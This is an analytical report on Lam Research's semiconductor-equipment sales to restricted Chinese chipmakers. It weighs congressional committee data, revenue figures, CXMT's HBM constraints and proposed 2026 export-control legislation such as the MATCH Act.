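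Lithography is probably the main cause of SMIC's difficulties. EUV would let it print many fine patterns in one step, whereas multiple patterning adds cost and chances for error at every round. Multiple patterning depends on etch and deposition tools, so losing them would hurt SMIC, but buying more would not make up for the lack of EUV.

Lithography explains less of CXMT's difficulty with HBM. EconoTimes says that CXMT is making HBM3E with DUV machines, but Micron also made its HBM3E without EUV. Micron had full access to American etch and deposition tools and long experience making advanced DRAM. The lack of EUV may make CXMT's chips more expensive, but it can't by itself account for a yield of 20 to 30 percent.

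CXMT also appears to have enough ordinary DRAM capacity, which suggests that the constraint lies in the more specialised parts of the process. EconoTimes reports that CXMT has three main factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month. An Ascend 910C uses eight HBM stacks. If each stack contains eight memory chips, 300,000 Ascend 910Cs would need 19.2 million memory chips. If a wafer holds about 500 chips and only a quarter end up in working stacks, CXMT would need about 154,000 wafers, or roughly half a month of its total capacity. This is a rough calculation, and many of CXMT's lines may be unable to make suitable chips.

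Those parts include capacitor etching, through-silicon vias and copper filling, where Lam's machines matter, and grinding, bonding and testing, where they mostly do not. *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) reports that the sanctions have blocked CXMT from getting HBM tools and that it is turning to custom 3D DRAM instead. This supports the view that equipment is a constraint. However, CXMT has produced some HBM3E, so it must have access to machines for every necessary step, whether it bought them before the controls or from other suppliers. AMEC, for example, sells etchers for through-silicon vias.

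There is no public breakdown of CXMT's failures by step, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the HBM shortage comes from missing etch and deposition tools. Some of the low yield is normal for a new product and should improve with practice. If CXMT can raise yields on the machines it already has, denying it more Lam equipment will affect how quickly it can add production lines more than whether it can make HBM.

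## What Lam earned from restricted customers and what the figures prove

Lam reports its total sales in China but not its sales to YMTC, SMIC or CXMT. Outsiders have to estimate its sales to restricted companies from that total and from sales data that the House Select Committee on the CCP obtained from toolmakers.

### Lam's revenue from China

Lam Research's annual report gives total revenue and China's share of it for fiscal years 2023 to 2025, which end in late June. Its quarterly releases put China's share at 43 percent in the quarter to September 2025 (Lam Research (2025)), 35 percent in the December quarter (Lam Research (2026)), 34 percent in the March quarter (Lam Research (2026)) and 26 percent in the June quarter (Lam Research). The amounts below are approximate because Lam rounds the percentages.

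| Period | Total revenue | China's share | Revenue from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | $17.4 billion | 26% | $4.5 billion |
| Fiscal 2024 | $14.9 billion | 42% | $6.3 billion |
| Fiscal 2025 | $18.4 billion | 34% | $6.3 billion |
| Fiscal 2026 | $23.2 billion | 34% | $7.9 billion |
| Quarter to 27 September 2026 | $8.3 billion | 35% | $2.89 billion |

China's share of Lam's revenue can be misleading on its own. It jumped in fiscal 2024 partly because Lam sold more in China and partly because flash-memory makers elsewhere cut their spending. In fiscal 2025 it fell by eight points, although Lam's revenue from China was about the same as the year before.

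The latest quarter is similar. EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue as Share Rebounds* (2026) reports that China's share of Lam's revenue fell to 35 percent from 43 percent a year earlier. But Lam's revenue from China rose by about 25 percent in dollars. Lam told investors that export-licence rules had already reduced its revenue there and might do more harm. This is consistent with the growth, since Lam might have sold even more without the rules.

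"China" in these figures means all factories in China, including foreign-owned ones such as Samsung's flash-memory plant in Xi'an and SK hynix's DRAM plant in Wuxi. Some of the revenue therefore comes from South Korean companies that the US government does not regard as a threat.

Lam's list of its most significant customers is little help in judging its sales to restricted companies. For fiscal 2023 to 2025, Lam names only Samsung and TSMC. It named YMTC for fiscal 2020 to 2022 but has since dropped it, along with Kioxia, Micron and SK hynix, so it may simply have started naming fewer companies.

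### The committee's two measures

The House Select Committee on the CCP published its investigation in October 2025. It had obtained sales data from Lam, Applied Materials, KLA, Tokyo Electron and ASML for their fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. These sales made up 39 percent of the companies' combined revenue in 2024.

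The committee measured sales to restricted companies in two ways. One measure counts a sale only if the buyer was already restricted at the time. The other counts every sale to a company that was restricted as of February 2025, even if the restriction came after the sale. A machine that Lam sold in early 2024 to a company listed in December 2024 therefore appears only in the second measure. Both use the committee's broad definition of "restricted", so neither specifically measures sales that needed a licence.

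Between fiscal 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies that were already restricted fell from 29 to 7 percent of its China revenue. Its sales to companies restricted as of February 2025 rose from 39 to 59 percent, or from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion.

The second group contains the first, assuming that no significant customer left the lists in the meantime. Subtracting sales to the first group from sales to the second gives Lam's sales to companies that the US restricted only later. The table applies the committee's percentages to Lam's published revenue from China.

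| Lam's customers in China | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already restricted at the time of sale | $1.3 billion (29%) | $0.4 billion (7%) | −$0.9 billion |
| Restricted later, by February 2025 | $0.5 billion (10%) | $3.3 billion (52%) | +$2.8 billion |
| Not restricted by February 2025 | $2.8 billion (61%) | $2.6 billion (41%) | −$0.2 billion |

That year, Lam's sales to companies that the US would later restrict grew about sevenfold, and the increase was larger than Lam's total growth in China. The committee says that Lam moved $900 million of sales away from restricted customers and $2 billion towards newer ones. But the $2 billion is the net increase for both groups, after the $900 million loss. Sales to the newer group alone rose by about $2.8 billion.

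The committee also mistakenly treats the similar size of the two changes, a fall of 22 percentage points and a rise of 20, as evidence of a shift. The similarity is a coincidence. The second measure includes both groups, so it would not have changed if Lam had moved sales from one to the other dollar for dollar.

### Did Lam redirect its sales?

The committee concludes that Lam "may have shifted some sales" to companies that were taking over the role of those already restricted. Its main examples of recently restricted customers are SwaySure, Pengxinxu (which it calls PST) and SiEn, a chipmaker in Qingdao. In October 2024 the committee's leaders told the Commerce Department that all three appeared to belong to Huawei's hidden network of chip factories. BIS added them to the Entity List that December. Between 2022 and 2024, all three were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of each of the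 five toolmakers.

Lam's fiscal 2024 ended five months before the listing. The report does not accuse Lam of breaking any law, and the committee did not investigate whether the toolmakers had complied with export controls. All five toolmakers told the committee that they complied or had adequate procedures for doing so.

Tokyo Electron is a useful comparison because, in most cases, US rules did not prevent it from selling to listed companies. Between fiscal 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies that were restricted later rose from about 23 to 30 percent of its China revenue, so new Chinese factories were buying more equipment even from a supplier that had little legal reason to favour them. At Lam, the same share rose from 10 to 52 percent. The companies' fiscal years do not match exactly, but the difference is large and suggests that US restrictions pushed Lam's business towards customers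 that were not yet restricted.

That could happen without Lam looking for substitute customers. If Lam cannot sell to one factory, it has more machines to sell to others, and the Chinese government can direct money to companies that can still buy. The committee's data are consistent with both this explanation and a deliberate decision by Lam.

The clearest case of possible substitution is from Pengxinwei, which BIS listed in December 2022, to Pengxinxu, which has the same state owner. According to a footnote in the report, Pengxinwei was a top-30 Chinese customer of only the two non-American toolmakers. Lam could have sold machines to Pengxinxu that it had hoped to sell to Pengxinwei, but it had no large business with Pengxinwei to move.

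Most of the $1.3 billion that Lam earned from already restricted companies in fiscal 2023 probably came from SMIC. YMTC was not yet restricted under the committee's definition when Lam stopped serving its advanced production in October 2022. SwaySure, one of the supposed substitutes, was founded to make DRAM, so it could not have taken over the work of SMIC, which makes logic chips.

Fiscal 2023 was also an unusually high starting point. Companies already under restrictions provided 7.5 percent of Lam's worldwide revenue that year, compared with an average of close to 4 percent from fiscal 2022 to early 2025. The committee describes the figure as "returning" to around 3 percent in 2024. So part of the fall was the end of a temporary peak, which may have come from a few large orders.

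CXMT could explain part of the rise in the other measure. The Pentagon put it on the Section 1260H list in January 2025, just before the committee's cutoff, so any sales Lam made to CXMT in fiscal 2023 and 2024 would count as sales to a company restricted later. CXMT was an established DRAM maker with its own expansion plans, so it would have wanted Lam's tools whether or not the US restricted other companies. Lam also reported stronger spending by DRAM makers and by customers in China in fiscal 2024 in its annual report.

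This explanation cannot be confirmed either. The committee says one toolmaker did not sell to CXMT but does not name it, so it might be Lam. SwaySure or SK hynix could also have contributed to the growth in DRAM. Lam's sales to CXMT's unrestricted sister company, Changxin Jidian, should not be part of the rise.

Some toolmakers gave the committee another explanation, which it put in a footnote. They said that customers outside China had reduced their spending in 2023, so they filled the gap by shipping orders that Chinese customers had placed in 2021 and 2022. If this was true of Lam, some of its fiscal 2024 sales came from orders placed before the October 2022 controls. That would not explain why so much of the growth came from companies that the US later restricted, unless those companies had the largest unfilled orders.

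Another footnote suggests that the doubling of Lam's sales to the wider restricted group was partly a recovery. According to the main text, the three US toolmakers' sales to already restricted companies fell by 56 percent between 2022 and 2024. According to the footnote, these sales grew by 16 percent, while sales to the wider group, companies restricted as of February 2025, fell. The committee probably swapped the two definitions in the footnote, because Lam's figures support the main text. If so, the three toolmakers' sales to the wider group grew by only 16 percent over two years. Lam's sales to the group may have been unusually low in 2023 after the loss of YMTC, which would exaggerate the growth in 2024.

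### Restricting companies or the whole country

The committee thinks BIS should stop relying on lists of companies. It wants a presumption of denial for selling anyone in China machines that can process 300 mm wafers, the size used for all advanced chips and many older ones. BIS would make exceptions only where a Chinese company already makes a comparable tool in substantial quantity. Under this rule, it would not matter whether SwaySure was a substitute for another company, because Lam would need a licence to sell to either.

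Lam's complaint is that controls fall on American companies while their foreign competitors keep selling. Its annual report says that the Entity List gives an advantage to international rivals that do not face the same restrictions. Sales in fiscal 2024 to companies that were already restricted support this:

| Supplier | Sales to companies already restricted |
|---|---|
| Applied Materials, KLA and Lam together | $786 million |
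| Tokyo Electron | $1.23 billion |
| ASML | $2.98 billion |

Lam's share of the American total was about $440 million, so Tokyo Electron sold these customers nearly three times as much. The American total is also only approximate, because Applied Materials appears to have given the committee its sales to companies restricted as of November 2024, including sales made before they were restricted, but not its sales to their affiliates.

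These figures don't show how much business Lam lost. ASML's lithography machines don't compete with anything Lam sells, and Tokyo Electron also makes equipment for coating and developing wafers, which Lam does not. Between 2022 and 2024, American companies' sales to already restricted customers fell by about $1 billion, while Tokyo Electron's and ASML's more than tripled, rising by at least $2.8 billion. Most of that growth therefore cannot have been business taken directly from American companies. Tokyo Electron probably won some of Lam's former sales, but nobody has published the product-level data needed to say how much.

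The same figures support the committee's view that the lists cover too few companies. Sales to already restricted companies came to about $5 billion, or 13 percent of the $38 billion that the five toolmakers earned in China. Much of the rest came from companies that the US restricted soon afterwards. Lam and KLA together received 20 percent of their worldwide 2024 revenue from companies restricted as of February 2025, but only 2 percent from companies already restricted when they bought. For Tokyo Electron and ASML together, the figures were 19 and 9 percent. A listing seems to reduce American toolmakers' sales to a company sharply, but by the time it takes effect, the company may have bought much of what it needs.

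However, a country-wide ban that applied only to American companies would make Lam's problem worse. Tokyo Electron could then sell without American competition to every factory in China, not just the listed ones. The committee accepts this and wants Japan and the Netherlands to adopt the same controls. If they refuse, it would use the foreign direct product rule to restrict their companies anyway. Both sides therefore agree that China can get around unilateral controls by buying from companies outside the US. They differ mainly over whether Washington can get its allies to adopt the controls, and whether the cost to the toolmakers is acceptable.

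The committee plays down that cost. It quotes the former head of ASML and the head of KLA, who both said in 2022 that if customers could not build factories in China, they would build them elsewhere. Lam's revenue outside China grew from $8.6 billion in fiscal 2024 to $15.3 billion in fiscal 2026, so the company is less dependent on China than it was. But its sales in China also grew over that period, so the growth elsewhere was additional demand, not demand that had moved out of China. Losing $7.9 billion a year would still do Lam serious harm.

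There is also disagreement about whether a broad ban or partial controls would help Chinese toolmakers more. A ban gives them customers, as YMTC's turn to AMEC and Naura showed. The committee argues that partial controls help them more, because they can replace one restricted machine at a time while learning from factories that otherwise run on foreign equipment, whereas a broad ban would force them to replace everything at once. By the committee's figures, Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023. Partial controls did not stop their growth, but there has been no broad ban to compare them with, and China was already funding these companies before the controls began.

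### New restrictions in 2026

In October 2025 Lam Research estimated that the Affiliates Rule would cost it about $600 million in revenue in 2026. The rule's suspension covers all of 2026, so the forecast no longer applies. Lam earned about $6.6 billion in China in the first three quarters of the calendar year, more than in all of fiscal 2025. A loss similar to the one Lam forecast could follow if BIS lets the rule return in January 2027.

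In April 2026 BIS used is-informed letters to halt some toolmakers' sales to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry. Lam's revenue from China fell from about $2 billion in the March quarter to $1.7 billion in the June quarter, then rose to $2.89 billion. Any effect of the letters is too small, or too mixed with other changes, to identify in these totals.

Congress is considering a broader measure, the MATCH Act. According to The Next Web, Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it on 2 April 2026, and two senators from each party introduced a companion bill six days later. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* gives the act's aims as stopping Chinese companies from using subsidiaries and front companies to avoid restrictions, and stopping allied companies from selling what American companies cannot.

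*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, says the bill would both place restrictions similar to the Entity List's on every factory run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC or YMTC, including their subsidiaries and affiliates, and ban sales of certain essential machines to anyone in China. The ban originally covered cryogenic etch tools, which cut very deep holes at low temperatures and are part of Lam's business. *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that an amendment removed these tools and left only deep ultraviolet lithography.

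The amended bill would therefore still restrict Lam's sales mainly by naming companies. It would change little at YMTC, where Lam already faces a presumption of denial, but would reach CXMT's older production lines and probably Changxin Jidian. Whether it would cover a future company like SwaySure depends on how broadly officials interpret "affiliates". A new factory with no formal link to the five companies could still buy Lam's node-agnostic tools if it made only older chips.

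ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that the bill would also write many existing restrictions into law, so that no administration could remove them on its own. This matters most for CXMT, which the Commerce Department has not listed.

Supporters want to pass the measure as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. China objected to the plan in July, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

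Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed to attach the measures. The negotiators had softened the servicing rules from an outright ban to a requirement that foreign companies get US permission to maintain restricted tools in China. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their controls. If Japan aligned its controls, or if Washington enforced the rules without Japan's agreement, Tokyo Electron would lose much of its advantage over Lam at the five named companies. The bill was not yet law as of 4 December.
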